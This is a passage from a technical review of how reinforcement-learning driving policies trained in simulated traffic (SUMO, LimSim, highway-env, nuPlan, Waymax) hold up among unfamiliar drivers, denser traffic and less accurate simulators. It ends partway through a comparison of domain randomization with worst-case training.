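If all drivers have the same parameters $\xi_0$, the training objective is $J(\pi,\xi_0)$. Two policies can have equal returns at $\xi_0$ but very different returns at other parameter values, so training does not favor the more adaptable one. Further tests in the same simulator can't distinguish them either, because they also measure $J(\pi,\xi_0)$.

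Lin and colleagues trained merging policies in three kinds of traffic. The reward rose at almost the same rate in all three and levelled off at almost the same value. But in later tests among drivers with varied parameters, one policy succeeded in 56% of episodes and another in 99.3%.

### Three kinds of traffic for training and testing

This 2024 experiment used two tasks simulated in SUMO. In the merging task, the policy controls a car's acceleration from 100 m before the merging point of an on-ramp to 100 m after it. The policy gains 1 point for getting through and loses 1 for a collision and 0.5 for stopping. It also receives smaller penalties for driving jerkily, making the following car brake, and merging much closer to one neighbouring car than to the other.

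In the freeway task, the car drives on a straight two-lane road, 1,000 m long, among slower cars. The policy receives the distances and speeds of four neighbours (the nearest car ahead and behind in each lane) and the car's own speed and acceleration. It outputs an acceleration and a decision whether to change lanes. Lane changes happen instantly. Training took 400,000 steps, or about 11 hours of simulated driving.

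In fixed-rule traffic, every car uses the IDM and SUMO's SL2015 lane-change model with the same parameter values. In randomized traffic, each new car gets its own values, such as a top speed between 7.33 and 9.33 m/s instead of exactly 8.33 m/s. The values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one-sixth of the range, so about two-thirds of the cars have a top speed between 8.0 and 8.7 m/s.

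The third kind of traffic, which Lin and colleagues call high-fidelity, comes from another simulator, LimSim. Every half second, LimSim generates possible five-second paths for each car within 50 m of the ego vehicle. It then picks the path with the best combined score for collision risk, smoothness, and closeness to the desired speed and path.

Each policy drove 1,000 test episodes in each kind of traffic, and an episode without a collision counted as a success. These are the success rates for merging:

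| Test traffic | Trained on fixed rules | Trained on LimSim | Trained on randomized drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 98.5% | 76.4% | 91.6% |
| LimSim | 95.2% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Randomized drivers | 56.0% | 66.7% | 99.3% |

The policy trained on fixed rules fell from 98.5% to 56.0% even though the average driver was the same in both tests. The merging test randomizes five car-following parameters, and the fixed value of each is in the middle of its range. The randomized cars also vary only modestly in speed. Nearly all stay within 12% of the fixed top speed, whereas Kesting and colleagues' timid and aggressive drivers have desired speeds 17% below and 17% above the normal one.

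Training in LimSim did little to prepare the policy for drivers who behaved differently. The LimSim-trained policy succeeded in only 66.7% of episodes among randomized drivers and 76.4% among fixed-rule drivers, the simplest of the three kinds.

On the freeway, the same pattern is weaker:

| Test traffic | Trained on fixed rules | Trained on LimSim | Trained on randomized drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
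| Fixed rules | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| LimSim | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Randomized drivers | 80.4% | 89.0% | 99.4% |

Lin and colleagues then increased the rate at which cars entered the LimSim freeway. As it rose from 0.14 to 0.18 and then 0.20 cars per second, the fixed-rule policy's success rate fell from 98.9% to 93.9% and then 66.5%. The policy trained on randomized drivers kept a success rate between 99.8% and 99.9%, but drove about 0.5 m/s slower on average than the fixed-rule policy. Neither policy had trained in traffic as dense as that at the highest rate.

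The reward in these tests was a poor indicator of collision risk. Between the first and second density, the fixed-rule policy's collision rate rose from 1.1% to 6.1%, but its average reward also rose slightly, from 187.1 to 189.9. The reward fell sharply, to 109.5, only at the highest density.

Density mattered less in merging. With 59% more cars entering, the fixed-rule policy went from 95.9% to 91.9%, and the randomized one stayed near 98%. (The paper gives the first of these figures as 95.2% in one table and 95.9% in another, which does not affect the comparison.)

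### Why top speed mattered most

To find out which kind of variation the policy needed, Lin and colleagues repeated the training several times, each time keeping one parameter fixed and randomizing the rest. The last two columns of this table show how often the resulting policies succeeded when all the parameters varied.

| Parameter kept fixed in training | Fixed value | Random range | Merging | Freeway |
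|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 8.33 m/s | 7.33 to 9.33 m/s | 65.0% | 89.9% |
| Time gap | 1 s | 0.5 to 1.5 s | 92.5% | 98.5% |
| Strongest braking | 4.5 m/s² | 3.5 to 5.5 m/s² | 94.2% | 99.4% |
| Maximum acceleration | 2.6 m/s² | 1.8 to 3.4 m/s² | 97.3% | 98.3% |
| Acceleration exponent | 4 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 99.9% | 97.2% |
| Eagerness to change lanes for speed (lcSpeedGain) | 1 | 0 to 100 | not tested | 100% |
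| Assertiveness in lane changes (lcAssertive) | 1 | 1 to 5 | not tested | 97.7% |
| All of them | | | 56.0% | 80.4% |
| None of them | | | 99.3% | 99.4% |

In merging, randomizing everything except top speed raised success only from 56.0% to 65.0%. The gain was probably small because a shared top speed makes the speed inputs nearly constant, so the network never learns to use them. In 12 seconds, a car at 8.33 m/s covers 100 m and a car at 9 m/s covers 108 m. A policy that ignores this difference misjudges the faster car's position by more than a car length, although it can correct some of the error as new observations arrive. Unequal top speeds also change the spacing between cars, because faster cars catch up with slower ones and bunch up behind them.

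The policy's input includes each car's speed but not its driver's preferred time gap. The policy's failure among cars with different top speeds therefore comes from not having learned to use the speeds in its input.

In LimSim traffic, the merging policy trained without varied top speeds did about as well as the one trained without varied time gaps. They succeeded in 93.7% and 94.1% of episodes, a difference well within chance for 1,000 episodes each. Top speed has such a large effect in the table partly because the test traffic there varies it.

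### How far these results reach

The traffic in this study was much slower than highway traffic. The default top speed of the other cars was 8.33 m/s, or 30 km/h, while the ego vehicle averaged about 16 m/s on the LimSim freeway. A car that brakes at 4.5 m/s² needs less than 8 m to stop from 8.33 m/s but about 69 m from 25 m/s. On a real highway, a policy would have to respond to a slower car much earlier, and the experiment did not test whether it could.

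LimSim's traffic is also simulated. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that its averages and spread resemble those of a real dataset, but its drivers follow a hand-written cost function. The study used no recorded traffic or real vehicles, and in the conclusion they list a test on a real car as future work.

The largest gap, 56.0% for the fixed-rule policy against 99.3% for the randomized policy, comes from a test that favours the randomized policy by design. The test drivers came from the same distribution as the randomized policy's training drivers but were out-of-distribution for the fixed-rule policy. LimSim is a fairer test because neither policy trained there. At the original density, randomization reduced failures from 4.8% to 1.8% in merging and from 1.1% to 0.1% on the freeway, which are useful but much smaller gains. The dense freeway test, with 66.5% against 99.9%, is better evidence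 of a serious weakness in the fixed-rule policy, and the randomized policy's success shows that a policy could handle that traffic.

Varying the drivers in training also reduced success in the original merging traffic. The randomized policy succeeded in 91.6% of episodes there and the fixed-rule policy in 98.5%, so the randomized policy failed more than five times as often. In the original traffic, every driver has the central values of the randomized range, which almost never happens in randomized traffic. The randomized policy may, for example, have learned to wait for gaps to change, which they hardly do when all the drivers are identical. Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

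They describe the parameter lcAssertive the wrong way round, writing that a lower value makes a car accept smaller gaps when changing lanes. According to SUMO's *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes*, the simulator divides the required gap by this value, so a higher value makes the car accept smaller gaps. Jakob (2021), in *lcAssertive*, a reply on the SUMO user mailing list, confirms this and adds that the default of 1 is already quite conservative.

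The mistake affects how the success rates should be interpreted, though not the rates themselves. With values from 1 to 5, the average randomized driver on the freeway needed only a third of the default gap, and almost no driver was more cautious than the default. The average eagerness to change lanes for speed was 50 instead of 1. The randomized freeway drivers were thus bolder on average as well as more varied, and the fall from 100% to 80.4% reflects both changes. The merging result is not affected by this problem.

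Finally, the tables give one success rate per training condition and omit the spread between repeated training runs. A thousand test episodes measure one trained policy's success rate quite precisely, but a second training run with different random numbers could produce a noticeably different policy.

### Two student experiments in highway-env

Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology repeated their training with five random seeds, though both are small studies. In *Evaluating the Robustness of DQN and QR-DQN in Traffic Simulation*, Toadere (2025) trained policies on a three-lane highway in highway-env, then tested them with one setting changed at a time. Some policies used an ordinary deep Q-network (DQN). Others used QR-DQN, which estimates 50 points of the distribution of returns instead of a single average. Two cautious versions of QR-DQN chose actions using only the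 lowest 10% or 40% of those estimates.

| Share of episodes with a collision | Training traffic | Four lanes | Six lanes | Aggressive drivers | 50% higher density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 20.4% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 24.5% | 81.4% |
| QR-DQN | 15.4% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 25.0% | 86.8% |
| QR-DQN, lowest 40% | 8.7% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 20.1% | 83.9% |
| QR-DQN, lowest 10% | 5.7% | 4.4% | 6.6% | 13.0% | 84.6% |

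Extra lanes did little harm and often helped, but every version did poorly in denser traffic. Caution reduced collisions in familiar traffic and among aggressive drivers, but not in dense traffic. This would be expected if the estimated distribution describes only the randomness encountered in training, since its lowest 10% would then contain no information about situations the policy has never seen.

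These policies were weak even in the traffic they were trained on, where DQN collided in a fifth of episodes. It had trained for only 50,000 decisions, compared with five million for Hoel and colleagues' truck. Toadere also used a discount factor of 0.8, so a collision ten decisions ahead counted only about a tenth as much as an immediate one. Because no policy was trained in dense traffic, the thesis's results don't distinguish the effect of unfamiliar traffic from the difficulty of driving in dense traffic. Lin and colleagues' freeway test makes that distinction possible, because one of their policies succeeded almost every time.

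In the thesis, the standard error of DQN's collision rate in training traffic was 5.9 points over five runs, or a standard deviation of about 13 points between runs. If Lin and colleagues' training varied as much, differences of a few points in their tables could easily be due to chance, though the fall from 98.5% to 56.0% would still be large compared with that variation.

*Evaluating the Robustness of SAC under Distributional Shifts in Driving Domain* (Polovina, 2025) seems to find the opposite about density. Polovina trained policies among 20 cars on four lanes and tested them among 10 to 130. The training algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, rewards randomness in the policy's actions so that the policy explores more. When the algorithm adjusted the size of that reward automatically, the crash rate never exceeded 2%.

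However, a separate density parameter sets the spacing between cars in highway-env's source code, and Polovina's listed settings leave it unchanged. Adding cars therefore probably made the line of traffic longer without making it denser. Toadere changed the density parameter, which placed the cars a third closer together.

Slow driving may also explain some of Polovina's low crash rates. Under highway-env's default reward, a car driving below 20 m/s in the leftmost lane earns two-thirds of a point per step, or 133 points over a 200-step episode. The thesis's settings suggest that it used this reward, and its automatically adjusted policies scored 143 to 152 points, which is not far above that level.

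In a second test, Polovina reduced the road to two lanes and made the other drivers aggressive. The policies trained with the smallest bonus for randomness then crashed in 64–71% of episodes, up from 12–22%, while those whose bonus was adjusted automatically crashed in at most 3%. More exploration in training may have helped, but the road and the drivers changed together, so the test can't show which change caused the additional crashes.

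### Highway speeds after training in a city

A shift in roads and speeds can harm a policy's performance less than a shift in other drivers' behaviour. Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, trained a policy by imitation on about 35 hours of simulated driving through streets and roundabouts in Parma, Italy, at an average speed of 6.4 m/s (standard deviation 3.7 m/s). They then tested it on new roads, including highways, at up to 90 km/h (25 m/s), five standard deviations above the training average.

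The policy receives an overhead image of the scene that shows obstacles, the drivable area, the planned route, and signs and signals. Using a method called flow matching, a neural network takes ten small steps to turn a neutral starting sequence into 64 pairs of future acceleration and curvature. The car carries out only the first pair, and the process repeats 20 times per second.

The collision rate was 3.75% on familiar types of road and 2.75% on unseen ones, and the car completed about 98% of its route on both. Ceresini and colleagues think the overhead image helps because the layout of lanes and obstacles looks similar at any speed. They add that highway driving involves fewer difficult decisions than city driving. They did not compare the overhead image with another kind of input, so their first explanation is untested.

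The difference between the two collision rates is too small to interpret. The paper describes only 100 test episodes on unseen roads, and 2.75% of 100 is not a whole number of collisions, so the figure may be an average over several runs. Three collisions in 100 episodes would be consistent with a true rate of about 0.6% to 8.5%. The unseen roads also included new city scenes, and the paper gives no separate collision rate for highways.

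The other drivers followed the IDM in both training and testing, with individual levels of aggressiveness, so this policy was tested on new roads and speeds but not on a new kind of driver. Most collisions still involved aggressive drivers who cut in with too little space or came up from behind much too fast. Ceresini and colleagues consider most of these collisions unavoidable. This policy's input is a single image with no history, so it has little chance to detect such a driver early.

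At a highway speed of 25 m/s, the car also could not stop in time for a stationary vehicle in its lane, even if it braked as soon as the vehicle appeared in the image. The image reaches 96 m ahead, but stopping takes 104 m at the policy's maximum braking rate of 3 m/s². The collision rate does not reflect this limit in the design.

### Changing one thing at a time

A policy's score can fall in a new test because the situation is unfamiliar or because it is harder. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) address this in *Fail2Drive* with pairs of routes in CARLA that have the same location, road and traffic and differ in only one feature, such as an unfamiliar obstacle. The 100 pairs are on town and rural roads, not highways, but no highway test described here isolates the effect of a shift as cleanly.

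Seven learned driving systems all did worse on the changed routes. On average, their success rates fell by 22.8% of the original value, or about 15 percentage points. Of the seven, PlanT 2.0 had the highest success rate on the familiar routes and the largest drop, from 85.0% to 58.0%. A rule-based planner's success rate fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%. This shows that the changed routes were solvable, but it doesn't show that rule-based planners generalize better, because the researchers had extended the planner to handle the new scenarios.

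PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so perception errors cannot explain its failures. It reliably avoided a familiar type of construction site, but when the experimenters removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign, its score fell from 100 to 0. It had apparently learned to react to the cones rather than the blocked lane.

The performance of four of the better systems fell most in scenarios that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a fully blocked road or staying behind pedestrians walking in the lane. In these scenarios, a score combining driving quality and success fell by 53.6% on average, compared with 7.2% when the systems had to brake for something that looked unfamiliar. The systems often kept driving along the lane when they should have stopped.

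One scenario directly tests whether policies depend on scripted drivers. In CARLA's standard version, an emergency vehicle takes the ego vehicle's right of way. When Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced the emergency vehicle with an ordinary car, PlanT 2.0 and another system, SimLingo, collided noticeably more often. Both seem to have learned that only emergency vehicles break the right-of-way rules.

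Paired tests could also show how much of the fall to 56.0% in Lin and colleagues' experiment came from top speed alone. The experiment did not isolate that effect because its randomized traffic varied at least five parameters at once, and its ablation changed the training rather than the test. A paired test would run the fixed-rule policy twice from the same starting positions, once with equal top speeds and once with unequal ones.

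## Which parts of simulator fidelity affect transfer

The tests described so far changed the drivers, the road or an obstacle and kept the rest of the simulator the same. On a real highway, the brakes, sensors and delays also differ from those in training. Fidelity is how accurately a simulator reproduces chosen properties of real traffic, vehicles or sensors, so a simulator can have high fidelity in one respect and low in another.

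*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) divides a driving test into six components: the road and its conditions, other road users, perception, localization, actuation, and the computer that runs the driving software. For a highway policy, four categories are enough: traffic behaviour, vehicle dynamics, sensing and timing.

### What a policy can learn from an inaccurate simulator

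A policy trained among simulated drivers who behave unrealistically can learn to rely on reactions that real drivers may not show, such as always braking in time. If the vehicle dynamics are inaccurate, it also learns the wrong distances for manoeuvres such as braking. In a simulator that carries out every command exactly, a truck that brakes at 4 m/s² from 25 m/s stops in 78 m. If the real brakes take half a second to respond and then deliver 80% of the commanded deceleration, the truck needs 110 m, and a policy trained in the simulator may start braking 32 m too late.

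Steering has a similar problem in Lin and colleagues' simulation, where cars changed lanes instantly. If a real lane change takes four seconds and a car in the next lane is closing at 5 m/s, the gap shrinks by 20 m during the manoeuvre.

A simulator that gives the policy a list of exact positions includes vehicles hidden behind others. The policy may learn to brake for a stopped car two vehicles ahead, which a real camera would not detect until the vehicle in between moved aside. Exact positions also lack the noise of real measurements. If each measured gap has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the car estimates its closing speed from two measurements taken 0.1 s apart, the error in that speed has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.5/0.1 \approx 7$ m/s. Averaging over more measurements reduces the noise, but the estimate then lags behind the true speed. A policy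 that has learned to respond sharply to small speed differences will also respond to noise.

Delays can make a policy unstable. Let $u$ be the speed difference from the car ahead, and suppose the policy corrects it in proportion to its size:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -k\,u(t-\tau)$$

Here $k$ is the strength of the correction and $\tau$ is the total delay between a measurement and the vehicle's response. Without a delay, any positive $k$ removes the difference, and a larger $k$ removes it faster, so training can favour a large $k$. With a delay, the difference shrinks to zero only if $k\tau < \pi/2$, or about 1.57. A policy with $k = 4$ per second is stable in a simulator without delay. On a vehicle with a half-second delay, $k\tau$ is 2, and the car speeds up and slows down by increasing amounts until it reaches the limits of its engine or brakes.

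These calculations show how each inaccuracy could harm a policy, but not how often it does. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the reality gap. In 76% of them, researchers tried to reduce the gap, mostly by making scenarios, road users or perception more realistic. Braking and delays have received less attention.

### Realism, rankings and failures

A simulator can look realistic without being a good test of a driving policy. Photorealistic images make no difference to a policy that receives only positions and speeds. But a crude simulator that lowers every policy's success rate by 10 points still ranks the policies correctly, so a developer can use it to choose between them.

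Finding a policy's weaknesses requires more than matching its real failure rate, because the simulated failures must occur in the same situations as the real ones. Suppose a policy would fail in 10 of 100 real situations and in 10 of their simulated versions, but only two of the failures coincide. The failure rates are equal, but the simulation has missed eight real failures, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence, and has produced eight false alarms, which lead engineers to fix problems that exist only in the simulator.

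A traffic model can also change how policies rank if some depend on it more than others. For example, if simulated drivers always brake for a car that cuts in, a policy that relies on this looks efficient and one that waits for a larger gap looks slow, even though the second could be safer on a real road.

### One cut-in, several kinds of follower

If the ego vehicle moves into a lane at 22 m/s, 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 25 m/s, that car can avoid a collision by braking steadily at about 0.4 m/s².

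In log replay, the car behind the ego vehicle repeats its recorded motion. If the lane ahead of it was empty in the recording and its driver kept a constant speed, the replayed car hits the back of the ego vehicle after four seconds. *CaRL* (2025), which presents a driving policy of the same name, points out that replayed traffic can even hit an ego vehicle that is standing still.

An IDM follower yields, but it usually brakes much too hard. With Kesting and colleagues' values for a normal driver, the desired gap $s^*$ is 62 m, five times the actual gap, and the formula gives a deceleration of 36 m/s². That is about four times what tyres can achieve on a dry road, so a simulator has to cap it. The follower then brakes as if in an emergency, when easing off the accelerator might have been enough. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov et al., 2025) describes the same behaviour in nuPlan,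 a widely used test for driving policies. Its IDM drivers ignore cars in adjacent lanes, so they don't respond to a lane change until it has happened, and then they brake too hard.

A human follower might ease off, brake firmly, or speed up to keep the ego vehicle out. If the follower accelerates at 1 m/s², the cars collide after 2.7 s unless the ego vehicle gives up the lane. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that estimates whether each nearby driver is responding to the ego vehicle. It compares the car's observed motion with two predictions, one in which the driver responds and one in which the driver does not. If both start at 50% and the next observation is four times as likely for an unresponsive driver, the probability of a responsive one falls to 20%, and the planner relies less on cooperation. Simulated traffic in which every follower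 yields does not test this part of the planner.

Learned traffic models imitate recorded drivers and can, in principle, reproduce both yielding and blocking. Whether both appear in a test depends on how the simulator chooses among the model's predicted actions. If 70% of drivers would yield in a given situation, a simulator that always picks the most likely action produces yielding every time, while one that samples actions according to their predicted probabilities produces blocking in about 30% of runs. The model's predictions are also least reliable for close cut-ins, which are rare in recordings.

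| Other traffic | Follower after the cut-in | Likely effect on training | Likely effect on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Keeps to the recorded path and may hit the ego vehicle | The policy waits for gaps that need no cooperation | Includes collisions that a driver would have avoided |
| Fixed rules (IDM) | Brakes, often too hard | The policy accepts gaps that are too small | Hides the weaknesses of assertive policies |
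| Learned model | Usually reacts as recorded drivers did, but is less reliable in rare situations | The policy learns common reactions and may exploit the model's errors | Varies with the model and how it selects actions |

In *Waymax*, Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) measured some of these effects in simulated city driving. Each scene in their simulator starts from a Waymo recording, and the other cars either replay their recorded motion or follow the recorded path at speeds set by the IDM. The researchers trained policies with a deep Q-network three times in each kind of traffic, with penalties for collisions and leaving the road.

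| Training traffic | Collisions in replayed traffic | Collisions in IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 8.67% | 4.91% |
| IDM | 25.15% | 6.50% |

The IDM-trained policies collided almost four times as often in replayed traffic as in IDM traffic. Some of those collisions are artificial, since replayed cars cannot brake in response to the policy's car. But the replay-trained policies collided only about a third as often as the IDM-trained ones among the same replayed cars. Fu and colleagues think the IDM-trained policies had little need to learn to avoid collisions, because IDM cars stop for them.

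### Replacing IDM drivers with learned ones

Two studies from late 2025 replaced nuPlan's IDM drivers with learned ones and retested existing planners. nuPlan uses about 1,300 hours of recorded city driving, so its results apply to highways only indirectly. It can test a planner in replayed or reactive traffic, as *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes. nuPlan scores each 15-second scenario from 0 to 100 for progress, safety margin and comfort. An at-fault collision or leaving the drivable area reduces the score to zero.

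Hagedorn and colleagues used SMART, a neural network that predicts the next half-second of every vehicle's motion much as a language model predicts the next word. Nearly all planners' scores fell. In 1,090 scenarios of mixed difficulty, planners that imitate human drivers lost 5.2 points on average, while rule-based planners lost 2.0. In 280 harder scenarios, the imitating planners lost 2.8 points and the rule-based planners lost 4.5.

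The ranking of the 13 planners hardly changed in either the mixed or the harder scenarios, although the paper concludes that IDM traffic distorts rankings. Not counting ties, one pair swapped places in the mixed scenarios and two pairs did in the harder ones. In high-speed scenarios, the closest to highway driving, score changes ranged from a loss of 6.9 points to a gain of 2.3.

The planners' ranking shifted much more on lane changes through dense traffic. Among IDM drivers, the learned planner PlanTF led with 74 points, and the policy CaRL scored 66. Among SMART drivers, PlanTF fell to 42 and CaRL to 29, while a simple planner that uses the IDM led with 53. Rule-based planners tended to stay in their lane when no gap was available, whereas learned planners failed more abruptly. However, the test had only ten scenarios at each traffic density, so one failure could change a planner's average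 by up to ten points.

The other study, *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025), found that learned traffic favours the opposite kind of planner. It generated traffic with a diffusion model, a neural network that produces trajectories by removing noise step by step. Both studies tested several of the same planners in the same set of hard scenarios, and their scores in IDM traffic agree to within about a point for the cases below.

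| Planner | IDM traffic (Hagedorn / Peng) | SMART traffic | Diffusion traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 76 / 75.2 | 74 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 76 / 76.1 | 72 | 67.4 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68 / 68.8 | 63 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 59 / 60.3 | 58 | 73.4 |
| Recorded human path | 69 / 68.8 | 64 | 85.9 |

PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points with SMART drivers but loses to it by 8 with diffusion-model drivers. Peng and colleagues take the learned planners' higher scores as evidence that their benchmark tests interaction more fairly.

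The last row of the table suggests another explanation: planners that imitate humans may score well because they stay near the recorded human path. That path is fixed, and it is safe as long as the other cars behave as they did in the recording. In the mixed scenarios of Hagedorn and colleagues, it scores 94 in replayed traffic, 80 among IDM drivers and 76 among SMART drivers. In a random selection of scenarios used by Peng and colleagues, it scores 75.9 among IDM drivers and 94.3 in the new traffic, about the level expected from replay. In their simulator, only the cars that interact most with the ego vehicle react, while the rest replay their recordings. Neither study tests this explanation.

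Both learned models resemble real traffic more closely than the IDM does by several measures. Over eight seconds, for example, SMART's cars end up an average of 0.75 m from their recorded positions, compared with 9.6 m for IDM cars. But matching the recording closely does not show that a model reacts well when the automated vehicle departs from it. The test set *ReactSim-Bench* checks this with 2,636 scenarios in which the automated vehicle changes its recorded speed, direction or lateral position, and the simulated drivers have to respond safely.

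The older traffic models remain in use. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that popular simulators still typically use simple rules or recorded trajectories for the other cars. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) tests its planner, which corrects its own unsafe plans, only among cars that replay recorded trajectories or follow the IDM.

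### Two simulators with the same driver models

Two simulators can produce different traffic even when they use the same formula for driver behaviour. Chen, Carley and colleagues (*Purpose in the Machine*, 2023) compared SUMO with CityFlow, a faster simulator designed for training traffic-light controllers. They reimplemented SUMO's car-following models in CityFlow and gave both simulators the same vehicles and routes. They tested every combination of five car-following settings, six levels of driver aggressiveness, five levels of willingness to accept small gaps and two road networks, repeating each nine times for a total of 2,700 comparisons.

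The measures were ones that a learning algorithm might use, such as speeds, accelerations, waiting times and the number of vehicles in each lane. For six of them, the researchers calculated the root mean squared error (RMSE) between the simulators. They also compared how vehicles and queues were distributed over the network, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

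$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

All the differences were significantly greater than zero. However, neither measure can be negative, and both are zero only if the simulators agree exactly. Random variation within SUMO could be enough to make them positive, so this result alone is weak evidence of a systematic difference between the simulators.

In an uncongested network, the error in travel time was about half as large as in a congested one, but the errors in individual speeds and accelerations were larger. Two simulators can therefore be closer on total traffic but further apart on what a nearby car does next, which matters more to a driving policy.

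Replacing CityFlow's default car-following model with SUMO's made no significant difference to most measures. The simulators still handled lane changes differently. Cars in CityFlow change lanes only to follow their route, while cars in SUMO also change lanes to overtake. SUMO calculates car-following before lane changes, whereas CityFlow handles the two in separate threads.

The experiment used city networks with traffic lights. It shows that the simulators are not interchangeable. Because it included no comparison with real traffic and no trained policy, it does not show which simulator is more accurate or how much worse a driving policy would perform if it were moved from one to the other.

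### Errors in recorded trajectories

Recordings of real traffic contain errors too, and a simulator fitted to them inherits those errors. The NGSIM videos yield only positions, so acceleration has to come from differences between successive positions $x_t$, a time $\Delta t$ apart:

$$\hat a_t = \frac{x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}, \qquad \sigma_a = \frac{\sqrt{6}\,\sigma_x}{\Delta t^2}$$

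If the position errors are independent with a standard deviation $\sigma_x$ of 10 cm and $\Delta t$ is 0.1 s, the error in acceleration has a standard deviation $\sigma_a$ of about 24 m/s². Real drivers rarely brake harder than about 8 m/s². Smoothing removes most of this noise but also understates real hard braking, which is the most important behaviour for a safety test.

Some errors in trajectory data are systematic, and smoothing does not remove them. In *A Critical Evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Vehicle Trajectory Dataset*, Coifman and Li (2017) re-extracted some of the I-80 trajectories from the original video and concluded that cleaning the published trajectories cannot correct all the errors.

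A small systematic error can grow when a model fitted to congested traffic is used at higher speeds. If the software makes every gap 1 m too short in traffic moving at 10 m/s, the fitted model may end up with a time gap that is 0.1 s too short. At 25 m/s, the simulated drivers then follow 2.5 m too closely.

City recordings made by instrumented cars have similar problems. When Fu and colleagues replayed the Waymo car's recorded path, the car collided with something in 0.61% of runs and left the road in 0.32%. They attribute this to noise in the recorded positions and vehicle outlines. In 4.33% of runs, following the path exactly also required acceleration or curvature beyond the limits they set for a real car. A policy tested on these recordings can therefore have collisions in simulation that a real car would not have had, and differences of a few tenths of a percentage point between two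 good policies mean little.

### Validating a simulator and using it as evidence

Developers can check the parts of a simulator separately. They can compare simulated and measured braking distances, compare the output of real and simulated sensors on the same scene, and time the delay between a measurement and the vehicle's response. For traffic behaviour, they can compare the simulated distributions of gaps, speeds and lane changes with those in recordings they did not use to fit the model.

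Accurate parts can still produce inaccurate results in combination, so developers also need to run the same policy through the same situations in simulation and on a test track, and compare when it brakes, how close it comes to other vehicles and whether it fails. Intermediate tests help locate a discrepancy. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the real control computer receives simulated inputs, which exposes timing problems. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives among virtual traffic, which adds real steering and brakes.

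Few studies check several parts of simulator fidelity together. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies, of which 94% report some measurement or validation, but only 61 combine different kinds of measures, such as sensor accuracy, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Those 61 do not necessarily show which inaccuracy changes a test's result.

Under European and UN rules, simulation counts as evidence only if the manufacturer can show that it is valid for the purpose. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, including on motorways, allows simulation especially for situations that are difficult to create on a test track or in real traffic. The manufacturer must show what the simulation tool covers, that it is valid for the situation, and how its results correlate with physical tests.

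Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to establish the credibility of their whole simulation toolchain, judged by its capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. They must document its assumptions, known limits and data sources, and validate the models of the vehicle, sensors and environment as well as the complete system. Good validation results for braking behind a slower car would therefore not be enough to justify a simulated cut-in test, where the outcome also depends on how the following car reacts.

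### Whether more fidelity helps training

A simulator's errors harm training only if they change which action appears best. If a simulator underestimates the return of every action by the same amount, the policy learns the same behaviour. A small error in how a following car reacts can matter much more if it makes an unsafe merge look better than waiting.

More realistic reactions do not guarantee a better policy. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, policies trained among replayed cars had fewer collisions than IDM-trained policies, even in IDM traffic, though the difference was modest and came from few training runs. A policy that Lin and colleagues trained in supposedly high-fidelity traffic also transferred poorly to other drivers. However, replayed cars do not yield, so training among them could make a policy too hesitant to merge in dense traffic.

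More detailed simulators also take more computing time. CityFlow's developers reported that it runs more than 20 times as fast as SUMO, so the same computer could provide 20 times as much driving experience. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on traffic lights in which policies performed worse when they were given unnecessary information or lacked information they needed. They suggest training first in a fast simulator and then in a more detailed one, but did not test this.

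CaRL was trained by reinforcement learning among nuPlan's IDM drivers, yet it scored highest of all the planners when Hagedorn and colleagues tested them among SMART drivers, with 90 points in the mixed scenarios and 82 in the harder ones. Learning from the consequences of its own actions seems to have mattered more there than training among realistic drivers. However, its score in dense lane changes fell from 66 to 29, which suggests that the IDM drivers had not prepared it to compete with others for the same gap. Hagedorn and colleagues propose training CaRL among SMART drivers as a next step.

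## Training in more varied traffic: randomization, self-play and adversarial drivers

A developer who cannot build one accurate traffic model can instead train a policy in many kinds of traffic, none of which has to match the real road. The aim is for real traffic to fall within the range covered in training, so that drivers with unusual habits are no longer out-of-distribution.

### Average and worst-case return

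Domain randomization means training in simulations whose parameters vary at random within set ranges. Lin and colleagues trained their merging policy this way, and it performed well among varied IDM drivers. Such training maximizes the objective given earlier, $\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}[J(\pi,\xi)]$, the policy's average return among drivers whose parameters $\xi$ come from a distribution $p$.

Worst-case training instead considers only the drivers in a chosen set $\Xi$ among whom the policy does worst:

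$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\xi \in \Xi} \; J(\pi,\xi)$$

Some invented returns for a merge show how the two objectives differ.

| Policy | Attentive follower | Distracted follower | Follower who closes every gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes small gaps | 10 | −20 | −20 |
| Waits for larger gaps | 8 | 5 | −20 |
| Never merges | −1 | −1 | −1 |

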